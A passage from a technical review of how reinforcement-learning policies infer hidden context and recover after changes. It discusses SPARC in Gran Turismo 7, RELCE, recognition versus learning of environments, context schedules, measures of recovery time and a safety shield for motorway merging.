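Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC on unfamiliar cars in Gran Turismo 7. They described about 500 cars by features such as mass, length, weight distribution, drive train and wheel radius. They then ranked the cars from ordinary to odd using an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how easily random splits separate one item from the rest. They trained on the most ordinary 80% and held out the other 20%, including a racing kart, a pickup truck and the Tomahawk, an extremely fast car that is famously hard to control. Some of the held-out cars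 have extreme feature values, and others may only combine ordinary values in an unusual way.

The team compared five policies on three tracks, with three training runs each. The policies were SPARC, Rapid Motor Adaptation, one that received only the current observation, one that also received the raw recent history, and an oracle that received the car's true features but no history. Grand Valley is a 5 km road circuit, the Nürburgring is 25 km long and difficult, and Catalunya Rallycross is a 1 km track of dirt and tarmac. The next table gives the share of held-out cars that completed a lap.

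| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 98.06% | 89.00% | 100% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.09% | 77.99% | 100% |
| Current observation only | 95.15% | 81.88% | 100% |
| History input | 92.56% | 86.73% | 99.33% |
| Oracle | 90.94% | 89.64% | 85.33% |

To compare speed, the team divided each lap time by the game's built-in driver's time in the same car and averaged the ratios. A car that never finished counted as 2.0. Lower is better, and each entry shows the ratio on familiar cars, then on held-out cars.

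| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 1.000 → 1.049 | 1.025 → 1.120 | 0.943 → 0.963 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 1.005 → 1.056 | 1.109 → 1.300 | 0.945 → 0.967 |
| Current observation only | 0.993 → 1.064 | 1.020 → 1.175 | 0.932 → 0.956 |
| History input | 0.990 → 1.083 | 0.998 → 1.120 | 0.929 → 0.955 |
| Oracle | 0.988 → 1.135 | 0.980 → 1.118 | 0.928 → 1.135 |

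On all three tracks, the oracle was fastest with familiar cars, and SPARC was slower than the policy with plain history input. But with unfamiliar cars, SPARC completed the most laps overall among the policies without the true context. Some of its leads are small. Judging from the percentages, 103 held-out cars were tested on Grand Valley, so SPARC's lead over Rapid Motor Adaptation there is one car per training run.

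SPARC did better on Grand Valley because it finished more laps, not because it was faster. Excluding the 2.0 penalties for unfinished laps, the average ratio is about 1.03 for SPARC and 1.01 for history input. But SPARC's average includes several cars that never completed a lap with history input, and those were probably slow.

Rapid Motor Adaptation did worst on the Nürburgring with both unfamiliar and familiar cars, completing laps with only 88% of the familiar ones. It lost 10 percentage points on unfamiliar cars, similar to the 11 points lost with history input, so its poor score seems to come mainly from weak training on that track. Grooten and colleagues blame the need to pick one saved version of the expert, because an encoder trained against a single version can overfit to some of the contexts.

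### Why the true context can hurt

On Catalunya, the oracle failed to finish with about 15% of the unfamiliar cars, while the other four policies finished with nearly all of them. The oracle's result has a standard error of almost 6 points, so its training runs must have differed a lot, but it also came last on Grand Valley.

Lack of history cannot be the main reason the oracle did poorly, because the policy that saw only the current observation also had no history and finished with more unfamiliar cars on both tracks. That policy's results also show that training could produce behaviour suited to most of these cars. Most likely, the oracle learned to rely on features such as mass and wheel radius, and drove badly when their values fell outside the training range. Knowing the car still helped on the Nürburgring, where the oracle finished with 90% of the unfamiliar cars and the observation-only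 policy with 82%.

SPARC's encoder may reduce the risk that the policy misuses an unfamiliar encoding. The encoder learned to output the encodings of familiar cars, so it may give a car outside the training range the encoding of a familiar one that handles similarly. Running SPARC's expert on the held-out cars would help test this, because the expert differs from the adapter only in the source of its encoding.

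Each car stayed the same for the whole lap, so the policies had time to infer its properties. The results don't show how the policies would handle a change partway round the track.

### Engine power, wind and new physics

In a more controlled test, Grooten and colleagues varied one racing car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal during training, then tested settings from 50% to 150%. SPARC, Rapid Motor Adaptation and the oracle were equally fast inside the training range. The next table covers settings outside it.

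| Policy | Completed a lap | Lap-time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.90% | 0.991 |
| Oracle | 99.27% | 0.996 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 99.17% | 1.000 |
| Current observation only | 98.75% | 1.013 |
| History input | 98.33% | 1.014 |

The percentages are consistent with a 21 by 21 grid of settings, 320 of which lie outside the training range. In 220 of those 320, only one of the two parameters is out of range. If that is the grid, then over three training runs SPARC failed once in 960 attempts and Rapid Motor Adaptation failed eight times.

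Rapid Motor Adaptation performed poorly on light cars with powerful engines. At 150% power and 50% mass, the power-to-mass ratio is 3 times normal, whereas the highest ratio in training was 1.67 times normal. At 150% power and 150% mass, the ratio is normal, even though both parameters are just as far outside their training ranges. How far a context lies outside the training range therefore depends on the combined effect of its parameters, and their individual values can be misleading.

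The wind tests used simulated bodies, five training runs and a range of winds twice as large as in training. In winds outside the training range, SPARC had the highest average return on HalfCheetah, with 10,018 against 9,034 for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 7,821 for the oracle. On Walker2d, SPARC scored 2,528 and the observation-only policy 2,496, too small a difference to matter given standard errors above 200. The oracle was clearly best on Hopper, with 1,710 against 1,348 for SPARC, so access to the true context doesn't always hurt performance outside the training range.

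An update to the game in March 2025 altered the physics for every car. The policies had trained only on the old physics, and the oracle's context described the car but not the update. The table gives completion rates on Grand Valley before and after the update.

| Policy | Familiar cars | Held-out cars |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 100% → 98.3% | 98.1% → 97.1% |
| Oracle | 100% → 99.8% | 93.2% → 91.3% |
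| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 99.3% → 95.1% | 95.2% → 81.6% |
| History input | 99.3% → 89.3% | 94.2% → 72.8% |
| Current observation only | 100% → 89.1% | 93.2% → 74.8% |

Grooten and colleagues take SPARC's result as a sign of how important it is to adapt without a full description of the context. But the oracle, which could not infer the new physics at all, lost almost as little as SPARC. The two policies that never had the true context in training lost the most. Perhaps learning how differences between cars affect driving made the other policies more robust in general. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across training runs.

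### Correcting a fixed policy

All of SPARC's policies learned from scratch. In a different approach, Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, started from a policy trained on recordings made under one set of dynamics, and kept it fixed. Their method, RELCE, trains a second policy to correct the first one's action:

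a = 0.75 · a_fixed + 0.25 · a_correction

The correcting policy receives the state, the fixed policy's action and an encoding of the last 10 transitions. The encoder learns to predict the next five states and a randomly chosen transition from the same episode. Its training objective also favors similar encodings within an episode, and the policy's losses do not update the encoder. In this second phase, the simulator scales the mass of each body part and the damping of each joint by 0.75, 0.85, 1, 1.15 or 1.25 and keeps them constant within each episode.

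The most informative comparison is with Adaptive BC, which adjusts the recorded policy by further training and uses neither context nor history. On Hopper, it outscored RELCE 107.8 to 97.7 inside the training range after 250,000 steps of practice with mixed-quality recordings. Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that applying more force is good enough for every mass in that range. That strategy could not work on a pendulum whose mass varied from a quarter to five times normal, where RELCE scored 100 and Adaptive BC scored 73.

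The ranking on Hopper reversed outside the training range. Nakhaei and colleagues tested each change 100 times and found that RELCE performed well over a wider range of masses and damping. It also did better on almost every setting of joint friction and foot length, neither of which had varied in training. They suspect that the heaviest bodies were beyond the motors' limits, in which case no amount of training could have produced the right behaviour.

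The encoder may not fully explain RELCE's performance outside the training range. Three quarters of every action comes from a fixed policy, which limits the harm unfamiliar inputs can do. Testing a correcting policy with no encoder on parameters outside the range would have separated the two explanations. The same weighting also prevents large corrections. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and the fixed policy outputs 1 when a reversed motor requires −1. The strongest correction gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which still has the wrong sign.

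### Recognising a known environment or learning a new one

Whether inference extends beyond the training contexts depends partly on what a network does with its history. *Context and Diversity Matter* distinguishes two mechanisms in models that predict what happens next. In environment recognition, the model stores a separate predictor p_e for each training environment e and uses the history only to work out which one applies:

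p(next | history) = Σ_e p(e | history) · p_e(next)

In environment learning, it estimates the rules directly from the history, without matching them to a stored environment.

If the robot on a line recognises only k = 1 and k = 0.5, then on ice with k = 0.25 it settles on 0.5, the closest value it has stored. More data only increase its confidence in 0.5, so the estimate stays 0.25 too high. If the robot averages its readings instead, its estimate gets closer to 0.25 as it collects more data.

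The paper proves a limit on the error of each mechanism in an environment that was absent from training. It measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With N training environments and a history of T steps,

recognition error ≤ min( c·(N − 1)/√T, D ) + distance to the closest training environment

learning error ≤ √( 2·|O|·|S|·|A|·log(4|O|/δ) ) / √T

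Here c is a constant and D is the largest distance between any two training environments. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of observations, states and actions, and the second bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A longer history reduces the whole bound for learning, but it never reduces the last term of the bound for recognition.

The second bound treats every state-action pair as something to learn separately, so it is very loose. For a grid with 25 cells and 4 actions, it applies only after about 360,000 steps when δ is 0.05. A robot that knows that only k can vary needs far less data, but it must assume that the unfamiliar environment differs from the familiar ones only in k.

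The experiments used models trained on cart-and-pole systems with random gravity, masses and pole lengths. Models trained on only 4 systems predicted those well and new ones badly. A model trained on 8,000 systems generalised much better, but it needed more than 10 steps of history to overtake the 4-system model. The range of the training systems mattered as much as their number, since 8,000 systems from a narrow range gave results similar to 16 from a wide one. Models that learned from history were evidently still limited by their training range. Longer training made the 4-system model worse on new systems, as the predictors it had stored for its training systems became more exact.

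A second experiment used camera images from randomly generated mazes. Two models were trained on the same number of images, one from 32,000 mazes and the other from 128. The table gives the quality of their next-image predictions in decibels (dB), where a gain of 3 dB means about half the squared error.

| Training mazes | Steps of history | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
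| 128 | 10,000 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | 10 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.1 | 24.7 |

With a long history, the model trained on 128 mazes predicted better in those mazes than the model trained on 32,000, but had about twice the squared error in new ones. When the experimenters shuffled some of the observations in the history, the 32,000-maze model's predictions suffered more because it depended more on its history. These tests measured only prediction, however. Even if a model infers a new context correctly, the policy may still misuse the encoding or lack the right behaviour.

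### Varying the context during training

A designer can also try to broaden what the policy learns to do by varying the context within training episodes. Mráz and Biedenkapp used schedules that included smooth waves, slow drift, random walks and sudden jumps. In one task, the length of a balanced pole ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 m in training. Each test kept the length fixed, and the test lengths outside the training range were 0.06–0.12 m and 0.92–1.32 m.

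When the policy could not observe the length, training on fixed contexts gave an average score of 410 out of 500 across all test lengths. A schedule that held the length constant for a random time and then jumped to another value raised the score to 463. The other nine types of schedule gave scores between 406 and 437. These results suggest that training on abrupt changes need not hurt performance on fixed contexts.

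The size of the gains is less certain because Mráz and Biedenkapp tried several settings for each type of schedule and reported the one with the best final test score. Training with fixed contexts had no comparable choice of settings, so part of the difference could be luck. The benefit also depended on the task. In car racing, where the hidden context was the position of a weight on the car, all nine schedules beat fixed contexts when the weight moved sideways, but only three did when it moved lengthways.

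Mráz and Biedenkapp's policies had no encoder and no memory, so the schedules cannot have improved inference. The schedules also did not make the policies visit more states. In the pole task, the policies covered between 6.5% and 6.9% of the possible combinations of position, angle and speed under every schedule. Mráz and Biedenkapp think the changing contexts act as a regulariser that stops the policy from specialising too narrowly.

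Observing the true context also hurt performance in a second case, a simulated two-legged walker whose context was the position of a load. The policy that observed this position scored 114 inside the training range, but −10 on one side of it and −48 on the other. Training had used only three load positions, and the policy apparently overfitted to them. Averaged over all test positions, it scored 31, while a policy that could not observe the load scored 92. When the load position followed a smooth wave during training, the policy that observed it scored 151. The wave gave the network many more values of the context, which directly addresses the overfitting.

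### When the weights have to change

The opposing view is that inference can only select among responses the policy learned in training, so a context far outside the training range requires updating the policy's weights. In the example with k = −0.5, averaging the readings gives the correct k, but a policy that has only learned to push towards the target still needs to learn to push in the opposite direction.

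Updating the weights takes time and data. RELCE and Adaptive BC each had 250,000 steps of practice. At 100 steps per second, the rate of the walking robot in Rapid Motor Adaptation, this would be about 42 minutes of uninterrupted movement. By comparison, that robot's encoder uses half a second of history.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reduces how much the real robot has to practice. The method records a batch of real movements, adjusts a learned dynamics model to match them, and then improves the policy entirely inside that model. The robot has to run several different policies in the new conditions, because recordings of a single policy cover few states and actions, and the model makes plausible but wrong predictions elsewhere. These policies are kept close enough to the original for the robot to stay controllable, which also limits how far the update can go.

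Failed attempts can supply some of the data, because they show how the world responds even though they don't show the robot what to do. *Juno* (2026), a method for robot policies that follow written instructions, therefore updates its world model on every attempt, then adjusts the policy only on attempts it has verified as successful. If the old policy never succeeds in the new conditions, the method has no data for adjusting it.

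Further training doesn't always work either. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents on a task for 5 or 10 million steps, changed the environment and continued training. In one task, a different key now opened the door. In another, lava that had ended the episode became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Some agents never found the shortcut, because the old route still earned the same reward and they had no sign that anything had changed. Balloch measures the speed of relearning only in runs that eventually mastered both versions of the task, so the figures leave out agents that never adapted.

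*RoboAda* (2026) may offer a middle course. It adapts to physics the policy cannot observe without changing the policy or a world model. It treats the robot as a black box that receives the policy's actions, and it uses the policy's own plan as the reference. On the line, a similar correction would compare the planned movement with the actual one. If the robot covered half the planned distance, the correction would double the next push, and if it moved the wrong way, the correction would reverse the sign. The policy would not need a suitable response to the new k, but its plan would still have to be good. The correction would not find a shorter route across newly safe lava, because the robot would already be following its old plan perfectly.

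## How quickly do these policies recover after a change?

An encoder can respond to a change within a fraction of a second, but that is only part of a recovery. Recovery time, the number of steps after a change until performance returns to a stated level, is made up of three delays:

- The detection delay lasts until the new transitions are enough to distinguish the new regime from the old one.
- The encoding delay is the extra time until the encoding settles at its value for the new regime.
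- The physical delay is the extra time until the body or system is back in a good state.

In the earlier example of the robot with swapped motor leads, a single transition is enough to detect the swap, but averaging 16 readings of k leaves the robot 8 units further from its target. Recovery takes about 16 steps: one to detect the swap, seven more to correct the encoding, and eight to return to where it was with pushes of size 1. With a window of 4 readings, recovery takes about four steps. A slower encoding lengthens recovery because the robot pushes the wrong way for longer and then has to return from further away.

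### How soon the evidence is sufficient

A classical approximation from statistics gives the detection delay:

detection delay ≈ log(T) / D

After a change, each transition raises the log odds in favour of the new regime by D on average. D is the information per step, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old regimes' predictions for the next transition. A detector adds up these contributions and reports a change when the total exceeds the natural logarithm of T, log T. This threshold limits false alarms to about one every T steps, where T is the average interval between false alarms that the designer is willing to accept.

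On the line, with noise of 0.2, a change of size Δk and pushes of size a,

D = (Δk · a)² / (2 · 0.2²)

The table allows one false alarm per 1,000 steps, so log T is 6.9.

| Change in k | Size of push | Information per step | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | 1 | 50 | 1 step |
| 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 3.125 | about 2 steps |
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | about 9 steps |
| 1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.125 | about 55 steps |
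| any | 0 | 0 | never detected |

The approximation is best when false alarms are rare and delays are long, so the short delays are only rough estimates. It also assumes that the detector knows the new value of k in advance, and a detector that has to estimate this value takes longer. Accepting a false alarm every 100 steps would shorten the longer delays by a third. Without more frequent false alarms, no detector can do much better unless the timing of changes is predictable.

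Halving the change in k quadruples the detection delay, but a smaller change also causes less error at each step before it is detected. Suppose a new target appears one unit away at every step and the policy still uses k = 1. If k has fallen to 0.5, the robot stops half a unit short each time, a squared error of 0.25. If k has fallen to 0.9, the squared error is 0.01. Multiplying each error by its detection delay gives a total squared error of about 0.55 in both cases.

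A small change can cause failure if the task has a sharp limit. A robot that jumps a gap with 5% to spare falls in if its push weakens by 10%. A small change also does harm if it reverses the correct action. If k goes from 0.05 to −0.05 and the motor can't push harder than 1, detection again takes about 55 steps. Over that time the robot moves 2.8 units away from its target instead of 2.8 units towards it.

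An encoder with a 16-step window never holds 55 readings at once, so it cannot detect such small changes reliably.

### Four measures of recovery

Experimenters can measure recovery in at least four ways:

- Return adds up the reward over the whole episode.
- Steps to a threshold counts how long the policy takes to regain, say, 90% of the reward available in the new regime.
- Area lost adds up the gap between the policy's reward and the best available reward at each step after the change.
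- Encoding error is the distance between the current encoding and the one the encoder eventually settles on in the new regime.

Two policies with the same return can recover very differently. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, the context changes halfway, and the best possible reward is 1 per step. Both policies earn 100 before the change. Afterward, policy A earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step, while policy B earns 0.8 per step until the end. Both have a return of 180, and the area between their reward curve and the best possible one is 20. If recovery means reaching 90% of the best possible reward, A recovers in 20 steps and B never does. If the threshold is 75%, A still needs 20 steps but B never drops below it. If the new regime lasted 1,000 steps, A would still lose 20 but B would lose 200. B may still be preferable if a reward of zero means that the robot has fallen.

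Encoding error helps identify the cause of a slow recovery because it reflects delays in detecting and encoding the change, but not the physical delay. For example, a robot on its back may have a perfect encoding of the friction beneath it and still need time to get up.

Run and Ding write that research on adapting from history still lacks a shared reporting standard. The experiments described earlier support this. The ESCP abstract gives a tenfold speed-up without step counts, the SeCBAD tests report mainly returns, the PACE results give a success rate, and OpenAI's hand experiment reports the time taken for each flip of the cube.

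Run and Ding propose measuring recovery by the area under the reward curve after the change and by the number of steps until the return is close to an oracle's. If an old regime comes back, they would also time the second recovery, since a policy that discards what it learned earlier may have to relearn that regime. They want papers to state what changes, whether the agent receives a signal, whether training included similar changes, and how much results vary between schedules of changes.

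Their most distinctive proposal measures the harm done by stale history. With J for the return,

stale-context sensitivity = J(valid history) − J(valid history plus stale history)

Both runs use the same policy weights, starting state and evidence from the new regime, so the difference between them comes from the old transitions. These transitions should show behaviour that earned a high return in the old regime, because poor examples are too easy to ignore. A related test keeps the new evidence fixed and lengthens the old history before it. If recovery then takes longer, the old history is outweighing the new evidence. This would happen if the policy's memory had learned to treat every episode as a single context.

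The same approach can separate the three delays. An oracle policy that receives the new context at the moment of the change has no detection or encoding delay, so its recovery time is the physical delay. Deleting the old transitions at the moment of the change shows how much of the remaining time is due to stale history, if the encoder was trained on short histories. Run and Ding propose these controls but do not report results from them.

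### Friction that jumps every 50 steps

A February 2026 test of *DADP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) shows that a return figure can leave much unanswered. *DADP* trained an encoder and a policy on recordings of simulated bodies whose physics stayed constant within each episode. The encoder learns by helping to predict the next state, but the history it reads during training comes from a different episode with the same physics. Friction in that episode helps to predict a walker's next position in this one because it is the same in both, but the walker's speed there doesn't help. This encourages the encoder to keep lasting properties and drop temporary ones.

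This worked well when the physics stayed constant. On a two-legged walker, a simple classifier identified the correct one of 25 physics settings from 99.3% of the encodings, compared with 27.9% when the encoder was trained on the immediately preceding history. The encodings also varied far less within each setting. Such steady encodings might change slowly when the physics changes, so Wang and colleagues ran the same trained walker with friction that varied during the episode. In use, the encoder reads the latest 16 steps.

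| Friction during the episode | Average return |
|---|---|
| constant | 4,100 |
| rises steadily | 4,348 |
| falls steadily | 4,105 |
| takes a new random value every 50 steps | 4,194 |
| jumps between 1.32 and 2.28 every 50 steps | 3,772 |

The encoder never trained on a change within an episode, yet only the repeated jumps between extremes lowered the return, by 8%. This suggests that a short window can make up for a good deal of missing training.

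The 8% loss could still have arisen in several ways, each of which would call for a different remedy. After each jump, the encoder's window mixes old and new friction for 16 steps, and these steps make up about 30% of a full episode. If the whole loss occurred in them, the walker earned about a quarter less during each transition and then recovered completely. It could also have walked slightly worse throughout the episode, or recovered from most jumps within a few steps and fallen after the others.

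The jumps may not have caused the loss. The 4,100 is an average over the training physics, which also varied the walker's mass and proportions. A fair comparison would use the walker's average with friction held constant at 1.32 and at 2.28. If that is about 3,800, the jumps had almost no effect. The paper's main results also include a lower figure for constant physics, 3,999, and measured against that, the loss is under 6%.

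### Robots with a stopwatch

*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of recovery time after an abrupt change on real hardware. The researchers flew a quadrotor in figures of eight, changed the wind once the drone was tracking steadily, and timed how long the tracking error took to return to its earlier level. Their recurrent encoder learns from real flights by predicting the errors of a standard physics model. In kinds of wind those flights had covered, the drone recovered in about 1 second with fixed weights. A rival method, which fits a new correction to its physics model after each change, took about 5 seconds.

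The 1-second recovery is about 50 steps at 50 decisions per second, and it includes all three delays. Xing and colleagues trained the policy with one fixed encoding per simulated episode, so it too recovers from changes that were absent from its training. Recovery here means returning to the method's own earlier error, which is easier for a method that tracked badly before the change. The encoder-based policy probably did not benefit from this, because its tracking error in the benchmark was 6.4 cm in strong wind, against 13.7 cm for its rival. The drone also got its position from a motion-capture system, and noisier onboard estimates would lengthen the detection delay.

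When the team cut a propeller, the policy needed retraining as well as inference. The error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm within two rounds of collecting data and retraining, and later to 12 cm. The 1-second figure applies only to conditions like those the encoder has already learned.

For a legged robot, physical recovery alone can take more than half a second. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026) tested a jumping robot's policy by starting it in mid-flight with the body at a random angle, as might happen after a computer restarts. The policy turned the body to within 5 degrees of its normal tilt in a median of 0.7 seconds, and in under 1.5 seconds in 99% of cases. The physics did not change, so the policy had no new context to infer. At 100 steps per second, 0.7 seconds is 70 steps, far more than the two or three needed to detect a large change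 on the line. Once a robot has lost its balance, a faster encoder can do little to shorten the rest of the recovery.

Some studies record only whether the robot recovers before a deadline. *Around the World* (2026) counts a drop or throw of a 270 g robot as a success if the robot walks stably within 5 seconds of first contact, which it did in 24 of 30 trials. This measure does not distinguish a 1-second recovery from a 4.9-second one. The six failures included a motor that shut itself off, a loose battery and a slipped belt, which a better policy could not have fixed.

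The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) tests a method that adds a limited correction to a fixed policy on a four-legged Go1 robot with weakened motors. The method had a larger area under the reward curve and better final performance than its rivals, but three of them regained 50% of their performance sooner. Limiting the correction presumably weakens the first response and makes later behaviour steadier.

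Falls can also distort average recovery times. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes two abrupt changes during a walk: a cut in the range of one leg's joints to 30% of normal, and a sudden load of 5 kg. A policy without adaptation typically lost its balance shortly afterwards and fell, while the adaptive one lowered its body under the load and kept its feet on the ground for longer. A robot that falls has no recovery time, so if experimenters average only over the robots that stayed up, a policy that falls after every difficult change can appear the fastest. Reporting the share of falls beside the median recovery time would avoid this.

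Engineers can also shorten the encoding delay by replacing part of the learned inference with a formula. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, compare the torque commanded at each joint with the torque that a simple model of the robot needs to explain the motion. The difference, r, changes when a load, a push or new terrain changes the forces on the legs. An estimate r̂ follows it at every step:

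new r̂ = r̂ + c · (r − r̂)

The policy receives the estimate r̂ as an extra input. After a sudden, lasting change in r, a fraction (1 − c)^n of the error in r̂ remains after n steps. With c = 0.2, this is 11% after ten steps, whatever the size of the change. Designers can choose the settling time directly by setting c, which they can't do with a recurrent encoder. A larger c shortens the settling time but passes more noise to the policy. Because r also changes at every footfall, the policy has to learn which changes matter. In simulation, Yang and colleagues found CARO more robust to sudden loads than standard reinforcement learning, adaptation from history and adaptive control, although its training included no special programme of disturbances.

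### Slowing down when adaptation will be too slow

If recovery takes time, a policy can act more cautiously until it has adapted. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* makes this a rule for a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness change without notice, as does the noise in the car's observations.

A recurrent encoder reads recent transitions and learns by predicting the next state, with an extra term that favours similar encodings within a regime. A second recurrent network forecasts the encoding 10 steps ahead. The distance between the forecast and the present encoding is the adaptation demand:

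A_t = ‖forecast of z_{t+10} − z_t‖

A monitor compares A_t with a capacity C. To estimate C, the designer takes all the shifts in training runs after which the rate of safety violations stayed below a tolerated level for the next 1,000 steps, and sets C at a high quantile of their sizes. If A_t is larger than C, the method predicts that the car won't adapt in time, so it lowers the reward for risky actions during training and tightens the limit on acceptable risk. A shield replaces any action over that limit with the least risky permitted one.

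The experiment compared agents that had either or both of the two responses with an agent that had neither. Each agent trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a violation, such as a collision or too small a gap.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
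| Lower reward only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Using both responses reduced early violations by about a third, but the shield alone did better in the later window and in the worst stretch.

These figures are weak evidence about recovery. The traffic changed with a probability of one half at every step, so a regime lasted two steps on average, and the early window, the first 1,000 steps after a switch, contained about 500 more switches. According to the paper, its measures do not capture recovery from an isolated switch. The unprotected agent's violation rates were 6.9% early and 7.0% late, as expected if the two windows sampled the same mixture of traffic. In milder tests, with switch probabilities as low as 1% per step, the method still had fewer early violations than the unprotected agent, but even at 1% the early window would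 contain about ten switches.

With changes this frequent, knowing the present regime also barely helps predict the regime 10 steps later, unless some switches are much more likely than others. The forecast could therefore have given the car almost no warning of particular changes. A shield that always applied a strict limit might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one. The results also omit how well the cars did their task, so we can't tell whether they avoided collisions just by waiting for an empty road.

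The capacity estimate C is also flawed because it uses only the shifts from which the agent recovered. If half of all shifts of a certain size end in repeated violations, the other half can still raise C above that size, and the monitor will treat such shifts as safe. Distance in the encoding also may not reflect how dangerous a shift is. When k goes from 0.05 to −0.05, the encoding may barely change, yet the robot has to reverse every push.
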